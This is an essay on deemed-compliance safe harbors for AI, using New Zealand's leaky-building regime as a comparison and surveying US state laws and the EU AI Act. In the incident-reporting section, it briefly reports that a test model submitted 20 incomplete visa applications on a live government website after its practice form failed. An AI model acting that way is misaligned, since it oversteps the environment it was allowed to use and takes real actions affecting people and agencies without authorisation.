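# What performance-based building code failures suggest about deemed-compliance safe harbors for AI

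## How a law treats a firm as compliant

A safe harbor is a legal protection that a firm earns by meeting conditions it knows in advance. Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) offer one to firms that adopt a risk framework, a published set of steps for finding and reducing the harms a system could cause. Stronger forms of this protection provide deemed compliance, which means the law treats a firm's duty as met once the firm has followed the named document, and no one checks whether the system is safe.

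People disagree about how safe harbors affect safety. Some argue that they weaken it, because a firm that can satisfy the law with a document has less reason to look for dangers the document leaves out. Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, complained that one Illinois bill left liability "diluted and reduced to compliance rituals". Supporters reply that many firms would otherwise adopt no framework, and that a clear reward gets them to do work no regulator could dictate in detail. Others would grant the protection only if outsiders check the firm's work and the firm can still expect to pay for part of the harm it causes. Illinois has taken up the first part of that idea. Its 2026 law on the most advanced models requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor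 every year from 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

New Zealand tried deemed compliance for houses under the *Building Act 1991*, which removed the country's detailed building rules. A new code came into force at the start of 1993. Layton describes what followed in *Regulating the Building Industry*. From the mid-1990s, a Mediterranean style of house became popular, with no eaves and with walls of plaster or fibre cement over timber frames that were often untreated. Wind drove rain into the joints, and because many of these walls had no drainage cavity behind the cladding, the trapped water rotted the frames. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Layton warns against reading that as the net cost of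 the Act, which also had benefits. Many builders had gone into liquidation or disappeared, so owners sued the local councils, and taxpayers eventually took on a share of the cost. Parliament replaced the regime in 2004. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the episode, treats the 1991 regime as a demonstrable failure. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) acknowledges that this is the common view but disputes it.

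### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

A prescriptive rule tells people what to do or build. After houses in North Carolina with plaster-over-foam cladding had trouble with trapped moisture, the state required any such wall to contain an internal drainage system from 1997. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) give this example in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, the inquiry that New Zealand's regulator commissioned into leaky buildings there. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule by looking at the wall before it is closed up. But whoever writes the rule has to know the right answer already. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an AI example where that seems feasible, a requirement that a chatbot respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline. It also describes a rule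 that would fail, because if regulators banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate through zip codes that correlate with race.

A performance-based rule states the required result and leaves the method open. Clause E2 of New Zealand's building code, on external moisture, is a plain example. As Scoop's *Advancement in Combating Leaky Building Problem* summarizes it, buildings should adequately resist the penetration and accumulation of moisture, and the designer decided how. The approach appealed because it left room for innovation, and Layton notes that Britain, Japan and Australia moved in the same direction at around the same time. For AI, Coglianese and Crum suggest the example of a car's braking system, which should pass the standard braking test whether or not it contains any AI. They doubt that the approach would work for general-purpose models,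 whose bad outputs can be too numerous, too hard to define or too hard to monitor for an outside regulator to set a test.

A management-based rule requires the firm to run its own process for finding and reducing risks, and to keep records of it. Building law offers only a rough example. For systems such as sprinklers, lifts and ventilation, the 1991 Act required the applicant to propose inspection and maintenance procedures, but the council had the last word on them and set them out in a "compliance schedule". Independent qualified people did the inspections, and the owner had to supply a warrant of fitness each year confirming that the procedures had been followed. Parliament exempted single houses, and the list of systems did not include cladding on any building. Management-based rules are common in AI. The European Union's AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management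 for high-risk systems. The 2026 Illinois law, as McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains, requires the largest developers to write and publish their own framework for catastrophic risks and update it every year.

Coglianese and Crum think this last type suits AI best, because the technology varies too much and changes too fast for fixed rules. They note that toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness declined after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They add that success is not guaranteed, and that plans need continual updating, and perhaps outside audits, to stay effective.

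A legislature can choose the type of rule and the strength of the legal protection separately, in any combination. New Zealand set a performance goal and let builders satisfy it by following optional, prescriptive instructions. The AI proposals typically start from a broad duty and let a firm satisfy it, or defend itself, by following an optional management framework. Both approaches allow compliance to be judged against a document instead of the duty itself, but an inspector can check a wall against a drawing more easily than a company against a process.

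### From evidence to immunity

If an AI system injures someone who then sues its developer, the wording of the statute determines how much it helps the developer to have followed a recognized framework. Statutes can give following a framework roughly five grades of legal weight, and the 1991 Act contains a version of each, though mostly in provisions that don't concern damages claims.

In the weakest form of protection, following the framework is evidence of reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the developer was careless, and the judge or jury decides how much weight to give the developer's compliance. Producer statements had much the same standing with New Zealand councils. A producer statement was a written assurance, supplied by or for the applicant, that the work followed certain technical specifications. The council could accept it "at its discretion" or ask for more.

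A rebuttable presumption is a firmer version of this. If the developer proves that it followed the framework, the court assumes that it complied with its duty unless the injured person proves otherwise. In an ordinary negligence suit the injured person carries the burden of proof anyway, so the presumption adds less than it might seem to. It helps more where the firm would otherwise have to prove its own compliance, for example to a regulator. The 1991 Act gave this status to certificates recording the approval of private inspectors and building products, which were sufficient evidence of their contents "in the absence of proof to the contrary".

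A firm that raises an affirmative defense must prove every element of it, but if it succeeds, it defeats the claim even though a violation occurred. Section 83 of the 1991 Act worked this way for criminal offenses. A prosecutor did not need to show intent, and a defendant could escape conviction by proving, for instance, that a natural disaster caused the breach and that they had adequately dealt with its effects. Defendants ordinarily had to tell the prosecutor within seven days of receiving the summons that they would use the defense. Whether an affirmative defense ranks above a presumption is arguable, because it protects the firm more but is harder to establish. A firm with poor records might prefer the presumption.

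Deemed compliance removes the argument about care, at least for the statute's own duty. The developer has to show only that it followed the document. The injured person or the regulator may dispute that but may not argue that the document was inadequate. Illinois now has a provision of this kind. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes a mechanism that lets developers rely on a qualifying federal standard, and California and New York have counterparts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Deemed compliance does not necessarily end a lawsuit, because unless the legislature provides otherwise, the injured person can usually still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In those claims, courts have tended to treat compliance with a regulation as good but not conclusive evidence of care.

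Immunity goes further. It bars the claim, so the court never considers whether the firm took enough care. The firm only has to show that it falls within the protected class, and the injured person must then prove an exception, such as bad faith. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that Gurevich criticized, is an example. According to the text quoted in The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if, among other conditions, it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly.

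### The Building Act 1991 as a model

New Zealand applied the last two grades to houses, in sections 49 and 50 of the Act. They make sense only in comparison with the ordinary procedure. Section 7 required all building work to comply with the code and barred anyone from demanding better performance than the code set. Councils checked compliance twice, before granting consent to build and before issuing a code compliance certificate at the end. Each time, the council had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the work would meet, or had met, the code.

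An owner could meet that test in either of two ways. Under section 49, the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, could write or approve documents for use in establishing compliance. Such a document "shall be accepted" as establishing compliance with the part of the code it dealt with, "but it shall not be the only means" of doing so. A construction method set out in one of these documents is an acceptable solution. Helm (2011), in *Understanding Our Building Legislation*, describes acceptable solutions as simple step-by-step instructions that require no special design expertise. The approved documents also contained verification methods, which are tests and calculations for people with that expertise. Any other method is an alternative solution, and the applicant has to persuade the council that it complies. According to Helm, the applicant might offer as evidence the method's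 history in service, expert opinion, a comparison with the approved documents, or an earlier approval of the same method.

Whether a method was accepted automatically or treated as an alternative solution depended on approval, regardless of its merits. In one dispute the Building Industry Authority treated a cladding system as an alternative solution because it had no current accreditation. It added the general observation that a builder who departs from one provision of an acceptable solution will usually need to add something else to compensate. Even the government's own advice had no force without approval. *External moisture*, the later Department of Building and Housing's booklet on keeping water out, carries a warning that readers should not rely on it as establishing compliance. The distinction matters for explaining the leaks because Hunn and colleagues concluded that in most cases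 it had become too easy to get cladding through as an alternative solution. If they are right, much of the trouble came through the route without automatic acceptance.

When an approved document turned out to be wrong, the Authority could withdraw its approval under section 49(6), "but the withdrawal shall not be retrospective". A house built to a faulty document in 1996 would therefore still have complied after the Authority withdrew approval in, say, 1999. This is fair to the builder, who could hardly have followed advice that did not yet exist, but it does not help the owner, whose wall still leaks. Section 49(3) excluded from any approval a provision that was inconsistent with the Act or its regulations. The code was itself a regulation, so a lawyer could perhaps have argued that a provision that produced leaking walls had never been validly approved. But it is hard to see how a council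 officer with many applications to check would have noticed the inconsistency.

Section 50(1) then listed four documents that a council had to accept as establishing compliance:

1. a certificate from a building certifier, a private firm that the Authority had approved to check building work in place of the council;
2. a determination, which was the Authority's ruling on a disputed case;
3. a current accreditation certificate, which the Authority issued for a particular product or construction method;
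4. compliance with a document that the Authority had prepared or approved under section 49.

Certifiers had to accept the last three. When a council accepted a certifier's building certificate, section 28 required it to reduce its own fee accordingly. If the council missed the deadline for deciding an application, section 40 deemed the application approved, provided that a certifier was to inspect the work and a certificate, ruling or accreditation covered it. Council officers could still inspect work that a certifier had passed, but the council could not refuse the certificate and had less money for a second inspection.

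Section 50(3) added the immunity. No one could bring civil proceedings against a council or a certifier "for anything done in good faith in reliance on" one of the listed documents. For certifiers' work, this was meant more to shift liability to the certifier than to abolish it. A certifier needed insurance approved by the Authority, could not limit its liability by contract, and could be sued for negligence for ten years after issuing a certificate. An owner who could not sue the council could sue the certifier, if it was still in business. Owners were worse off when the faulty document was the Authority's own, because the council was immune and the work complied for the purposes of the Act. They could only pursue the builder or designer for some separate fault, or sue the Authority, which Layton reports had not been found liable for defective work.

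When Parliament replaced the Act in 2004, it kept the rule that a council has to accept a building that follows an approved document, and Helm still stated that rule in 2011. The new law let private firms apply for a checking role, but under stricter conditions, and no firm held that role when Layton wrote.

In New Zealand, section 50(3) protected the people who checked buildings, but not the builders, designers and developers. They could still be sued for negligence for up to ten years after the faulty work, though a suit was worth little if they were insolvent or could not be found. Most AI proposals instead protect the firm that makes or uses the system, which limits the comparison. Section 50(3) risked weakening the council's incentive to check a building again, whereas an AI safe harbor affects the maker's own incentive to take care, and usually no equivalent body has to approve the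 system before its release.

In some of these rules, US legislators have named the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, published in 2023. Adoption is voluntary. Coglianese and Crum place it among management-based approaches built on a "plan-do-check-act" cycle, in which a firm plans how to control its risks, carries out the plan, checks the results, acts on what it finds and begins again. Like the New Zealand booklet on external moisture, the framework is guidance, and it has only the legal effect that a legislature or a court gives it.

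## AI laws and bills that protect firms for adopting a risk framework

As of December 2026, a U.S. firm that adopts the NIST AI RMF can expect little legal protection in return. Texas has a defense in force that refers to NIST's work, but it covers only state penalties, and the firm must also have discovered its own violation. Colorado repealed a similar defense before it took effect. An Illinois bill would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths if they published and followed a safety protocol, but it stalled in the state Senate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. These laws can treat a developer as compliant if it meets equivalent federal rules, which is different from adopting a voluntary framework.

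### Colorado's defense and its repeal

In May 2024, Colorado passed its AI Act, the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, loans, schooling or health care. Developers, who make such systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations* that the Act pointed them to the NIST AI RMF, ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI systems) or another recognized framework.

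The Act offered firms two protections, and only the second depended on a framework. The first was a rebuttable presumption that a firm had used reasonable care if it had done what the Act required. The second was an affirmative defense for a firm that found and cured a violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and was otherwise in compliance with the NIST framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. A firm that followed the framework but first learned of a violation from the attorney general could not have used this defense.

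Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued, and the Act did not let injured people sue under it. The defense gave deployers more reason to search for violations than to adopt a framework, because they already had to run a program of this kind. Developers had no such obligation, so the defense gave them a real incentive to adopt a framework.

No firm used either protection. The legislature delayed the Act's effective date from February 2026 to June 30. In April the AI company xAI sued to stop enforcement, and the federal government moved to join the suit. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami) describes this as the first such move in a challenge to a state AI law. It also reports that the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, while *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining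 order on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care, the risk management program and every reference to a framework. Firms that use automated tools in important decisions must tell people so, explain adverse decisions, let people correct their data and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law states in two places that complying with these duties is no defense to a violation of any other law. It still keeps some deemed compliance. A lender need not send a separate Colorado notice about a decision if the notice it sends under federal credit law contains what Colorado requires, and insurers already subject to the state's rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. These clauses mostly spare firms a duplicate notice or a second regulator.

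When an automated decision leads to a discrimination suit, SB 26-189 requires courts to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. This is proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, a court can make any party at fault pay the whole loss if the others cannot. The section heading includes the words "no joint and several liability", but the clause beneath it only avoids creating such liability and leaves in place whatever existing law permits. The 2024 Act did not let anyone recover damages, so the new rule was not a retreat from it. A developer is liable only where the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for. The law also voids contract terms that would make one of them cover the other's own discrimination.

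The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's suit could delay it. Levi and Ghaemmaghami add that the attorney general must finish writing rules before the law takes effect, but the clause that sets the date has no such condition.

### What the Texas defense covers

HB 149, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, has applied since January 1, 2026. Fryc describes it as an affirmative defense for firms that comply with the NIST AI RMF or another recognized framework. The statute is narrower than that. Section 552.105(e) protects a defendant that "discovers a violation of this chapter" in one of four ways:

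1. through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
2. through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave;
3. by following guidelines that state agencies have set;
4. through an internal review process, provided that the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognized framework.

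The framework matters only to the fourth. Adopting it gives a firm no defense under this clause if the firm found nothing wrong and the attorney general later proves a violation, but a firm that found the violation through its own red-teaming has a defense even if it has never read the framework.

The Texas defense is more generous than Colorado's was in another respect, because it does not require the firm to cure what it finds. Under the wording of section 552.105(e), a firm that discovered a violation and left it alone could argue that it is not liable. Separately, the attorney general must notify a firm and wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if within that time the firm fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent another violation. Section 552.105(e) also sets no deadline for the discovery, so it is unclear whether finding the problem after the attorney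 general's notice would count. A judge might well read both a duty to cure and a deadline into the clause.

The statute also contains a presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". A firm need not adopt a framework or do anything else to get it. The presumption's purpose is hard to see, because the bans that apply to private firms depend on intent rather than care. A firm may not build or use AI in a way that intentionally aims to incite suicide, violence or crime, or with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the statute, a disparate impact (a worse outcome for a protected group) is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. A firm that merely failed to check its system for bias has probably not broken this law, so it would need no defense. The intent requirement also limits the usefulness of the discovery defense, which would mostly help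 a company that finds out an employee or business unit had a forbidden purpose.

The attorney general enforces the statute and, after receiving a complaint through the office's website, may formally demand a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, training data, outputs and safeguards. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. Private citizens cannot sue under the statute, so the defense has no direct effect on a negligence or product liability case.

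Texas also treats a federally insured bank as complying with the ban on discrimination if it complies with all federal and state banking laws. This clause doesn't involve AI frameworks, but it is much closer to New Zealand's section 50 and protects banks more completely than the framework defense protects anyone.

### The Illinois bill on mass harm

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would also have covered private lawsuits. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February 2026. It applied to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. The shield was for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct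 by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

To earn the liability shield, a developer would have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely negligent, which is what most victims would have tried to prove.

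The protocol had to give a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, its thresholds for judging a model dangerous, its mitigations, its cybersecurity and its monitoring plans. The bill set no minimum standard for any of these. A developer had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could apparently have said it would use none. No agency or auditor was to check the protocol, so the first review might have been by a court after the disaster. The condition that the developer follow its protocol applied only "prior to the release", so on that wording a developer that neglected its monitoring afterwards would have kept its immunity unless it was reckless. A developer needed neither document if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

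The bill also contained three deemed-compliance clauses. Under the first, a developer that had already produced a similar protocol would have counted as meeting the conditions if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which deals with codes of practice for general-purpose models. Under the second, such a developer would also have counted if it signed an agreement letting a federal agency examine its models and publish information about the results. The bill did not make the shield depend on whether the developer honored the European commitments or on how the federal tests turned out. The third clause covered any developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's law for frontier developers, which grants no immunity, might have qualified, in which case a developer could have earned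 immunity in Illinois by doing what California already required.

*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed Wired's April report that OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it opened a path toward harmonizing state rules with national standards, and that the company had been "silent" on the liability clause, which some people took as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints an account of the testimony from the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing a stricter bill, SB 315.

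The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB3444 three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22. That is the last entry in the official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). A July copy of the record at BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, still showed the bill in committee.

Other state bills would also protect firms in private lawsuits. Fryc compares Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792 to the Texas law. These four bills offer a safe harbor from product liability suits, which the Texas law does not cover. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices and file a data sheet with the state attorney general covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and red-teaming results. A deployer would need only a risk management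 framework that incorporates outside standards. Washington's HB 2157 follows the Colorado model, with a rebuttable presumption for deployers whose framework conforms to NIST's or ISO's. All of these bills were still proposals when Fryc wrote.

### Equivalent federal rules in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting a year later, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework, so a voluntary commitment can add to a firm's legal exposure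 under this law.

Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the deemed-compliance clause. The state's emergency management agency must designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet three tests. They must have reporting rules for serious incidents at least substantially equivalent to the state's, be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits that are substantially as strict or stricter. A developer that declares to the agency its intent to use this route is deemed compliant "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard is a violation of Illinois law.

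Lawyers could disagree about how much of the Act this clause covers. It refers to compliance "with this Act", which suggests all of it. Morrison Foerster reads it as covering only the "corresponding requirements", so a federal rule on incidents and audits would leave other Illinois duties, such as those on whistleblowers, in force. The phrase "to the extent that" gives that reading some support. Either way, the clause does not affect lawsuits by injured people, because Section 30 preserves every right and remedy under other law.

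The NIST AI RMF would not qualify in Illinois because, although it is federal guidance, it requires neither audits nor incident reports. If no federal rule meets the three tests, the agency will have nothing to designate and developers will have to follow the state's own requirements.

California's clause is narrower. It appears in the section of SB 53 on reporting safety incidents and, in CounselStack's copy of the code, treats a developer as compliant only "with this section". A developer that relies on a federal reporting rule must still publish its safety framework and transparency reports under the rest of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the clause more broadly, as a safe harbor for federal rules at least as rigorous as "the standards under SB 53". California's Office of Emergency Services may choose to designate a federal rule, but must withdraw the designation if the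 rule no longer qualifies. The law has been in force since January 2026, but the clause has no effect until the Office adopts a regulation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has the same type of clause. Morrison Foerster notes that the New York and California clauses, unlike the Illinois one, do not require the federal rules to include independent audits.

In all three states, a state office decides beforehand whether the federal rule is good enough, and a developer cannot pick its own framework, as it could have done in Texas or under Colorado's 2024 Act. New Zealand's Building Industry Authority had a similar job when it approved building documents. However, the California and Illinois offices compare one set of rules with another and do not have to judge whether either set works.

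### The European presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act gives its strongest protection to firms that follow technical standards. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A firm may use other methods, but it must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption, much like a New Zealand builder with an alternative solution.

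The European rule differs from New Zealand's when the standard itself is bad. In New Zealand, a council had to accept a building that followed an approved document. A European market surveillance authority can find that a system fails the Act's requirements because of "shortcomings in the harmonised standards". A firm that followed the standard may therefore still have to fix or withdraw its product.

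Following the standards can also reduce outside checking. For most high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. For some biometric systems, the provider must bring in a notified body, an independent organization that governments have approved to assess products, unless it has fully applied harmonized standards, in which case it may assess itself.

The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027, largely because firms did not yet have standards to work from. The Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists. This is weaker than the presumption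 of conformity they would get by following such a standard.

The main provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | What the firm must do | What it gains | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Find and cure its own violation, and otherwise follow NIST, ISO 42001 or an equivalent | A defense to state penalties | Attorney general, afterwards | Repealed before it took effect |
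| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notices, explanations and human review | No defense under other laws | Attorney general, afterwards | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 | Discover its own violation; a framework matters only if internal review found it | A defense to state penalties | Attorney general, afterwards | In force |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and report, and follow the protocol until release | Immunity for mass harm, including from private lawsuits | No one in advance | Stalled in May 2026 |
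| Illinois SB 315 | Declare for, and meet, designated federal rules | Deemed compliance with the state law; private lawsuits unaffected | Independent auditor, attorney general and state agency | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Declare for, and meet, designated federal reporting rules | Deemed compliance on incident reports only | State emergency office | In force; the clause needs a state regulation |
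| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Conform to published harmonized standards | A presumption of conformity before regulators | Usually the firm itself, then regulators | Act in force; high-risk rules and standards behind schedule |

### Protection for firms that report incidents

Federal officials have discussed a different kind of safe harbor, which would protect firms that report what went wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. It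 put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration at that point as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

A month later the approach had reportedly changed. Emergent, a company that sells software-building tools, reported in a news item on its website, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, that the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. The limit would last 12 months, and perhaps longer. Officials worried that the threat of enforcement discouraged companies from sharing information.

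Emergent's account is thin evidence for a change in federal policy. It relies on an unnamed administration official and cites no memorandum or published guidance. It dates the meeting to November 14, a Saturday, but elsewhere puts it on a Thursday. Even by this account, the task force only gave advice, and each agency would decide when and how to act on it. A firm would be unwise to rely on that advice before an agency publishes a commitment. Such a commitment would cover only that agency's own enforcement and would not by itself stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing.

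### Voluntary standards in court

Judges have had little chance to interpret these safe harbors. Colorado's defense never took effect, and xAI's suit attacked the law as a whole. SB 3444 has not passed, the Illinois clause for federal rules is not yet in force, and California's clause needs a regulation first. That leaves Texas, where the attorney general must receive a complaint before formally demanding information, and must give the firm notice and 60 days to fix the alleged violation before suing. Most disputes there are therefore likely to end before a judge has to decide what "discovers" means.

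A firm that adopts a framework already gets some legal benefit, because courts admit voluntary standards as evidence. In a negligence case, an industry standard helps a jury decide how much care a reasonable firm would take. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a 2000 South Carolina case about a child injured on a playground, in which the appeals court called such evidence "often highly probative". In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines are admissible "while not conclusive".

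In a lawsuit, a developer can point to its compliance with the NIST AI RMF, and an injured person can point to a step the developer skipped, even though no law required it. Compliance does not settle whether the developer was careful, because a whole industry can be careless. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. The appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners at the time did not supply their crews with radios.

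Product liability is less uniform. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning. Fryc reports that most states and the federal courts consider industry standards when deciding this, while a minority, including Pennsylvania, do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), a case about a fall from a mobile scaffold, Pennsylvania's courts kept the manufacturer from telling the jury that the design met industry standards. They reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. An AI developer sued there under strict liability might not be able to mention its risk framework to the jury unless a statute allowed it.

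Following standards also matters when a jury considers punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. It usually counts as a sign of good faith, but Fryc collects three cases in which it did not protect the manufacturer. In one, the company had resisted a safer design because of its cost. In another, it had knowingly endangered people. In the third, *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (Tennessee, 2008), a minivan's front seat collapsed backwards in a crash and killed a baby. The company had followed industry standards, but it knew of the remaining danger and neither warned customers nor fixed it.

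Fryc goes further and argues that courts are already using frameworks such as NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases. Fryc's precedents concern playgrounds, cruise ships, ladders and scaffolds, cars and tires, and Fryc cites no case in which a court has measured an AI developer against the NIST AI RMF. The inference is still reasonable, since nothing in the older cases depends on the type of product. But a playground guideline can specify the depth of the surface under the monkey bars, while a court applying a management framework will have to decide whether the firm followed it well, which is much more open to argument.

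## The case that safe harbors weaken safety incentives

The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, suggests in *The Use of Independent Standards* that courts don't let compliance with a standard settle a case because they worry that producers who felt safe from lawsuits would stop improving safety. Critics of AI safe harbors similarly worry that a firm will spend on safety only until it qualifies for protection, and will move people and money toward the work that the framework records.

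Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on state bills to increase AI developers' liability, applied this criticism to SB 3444, the stalled Illinois bill on mass harm. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Weil calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". He said developers would have received "near total protection from liability" in exchange for meeting "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the exception for intentional or reckless conduct, telling Munis that the law typically ignores the state of mind of companies engaged in highly dangerous activities and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent where AI was involved.

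*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that companies under prescriptive rules have a reason to meet the requirements but "little reason to exceed them". A company that has to pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to find risks that no regulator anticipated. Weil's objection would probably apply to a stricter safety protocol too.

### A developer with two precautions

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. The developer can take either or both of two precautions. Measure A, a documented risk process, costs $2 million and cuts the chance of harm by 3 percentage points. Measure B, extra testing and a delayed release, costs $3 million and cuts the chance by 5 points.

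| What the developer does | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | What it pays under full liability | What it pays if A earns immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 2 | 7% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| B only | 3 | 5% | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 5 | 2% | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Full liability here means the developer pays for all the harm it causes, careless or not. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) explains that the developer's costs then equal society's costs, so the cheapest choice for the developer is also the cheapest for society. The developer adds measure B because it costs 3 and saves 5 in expected damages, so it takes both measures, at a total cost of 7.

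If the legislature now grants immunity to any developer that carries out A, measure B still costs 3 but saves the developer nothing, so the developer stops at A and the chance of harm is 7% instead of 2%. The developer is better off by 5, but the victims, whom it would have compensated under full liability, now bear an expected loss of 7, so society loses 2 overall.

The objection to the safe harbor is that it leads the developer to skip a precaution worth its cost. Full liability would not make the developer take every possible precaution, nor should it. In a similar example from Shavell, moving from moderate to high care costs 3 and prevents only 2 of expected harm, so an injurer liable for all the harm stays at moderate care, and society is better off.

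Weaker forms of protection can have the same effect. Suppose measure A earns the developer a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity, and the developer therefore expects to pay for only half of any harm. Measure B then saves the developer 2.5 but still costs 3, so the developer again stops at A. In this example, any safe harbor that leaves the developer expecting to pay for less than 60% of the harm removes its reason to adopt B.

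An exception for recklessness, like the one in SB 3444, can further weaken the incentive to test. Roughly, a firm is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. A developer that never ran the extra tests would at most be negligent and would keep its immunity. One that ran them, found a danger and released the model without fixing it could lose its immunity. A developer could therefore avoid both repair costs and this legal risk by not testing. A court might treat a deliberate refusal to test as reckless, but probably not an ordinary failure to test. This criticism hardly applies to the Texas defense, which rewards a firm for discovering its own violation.

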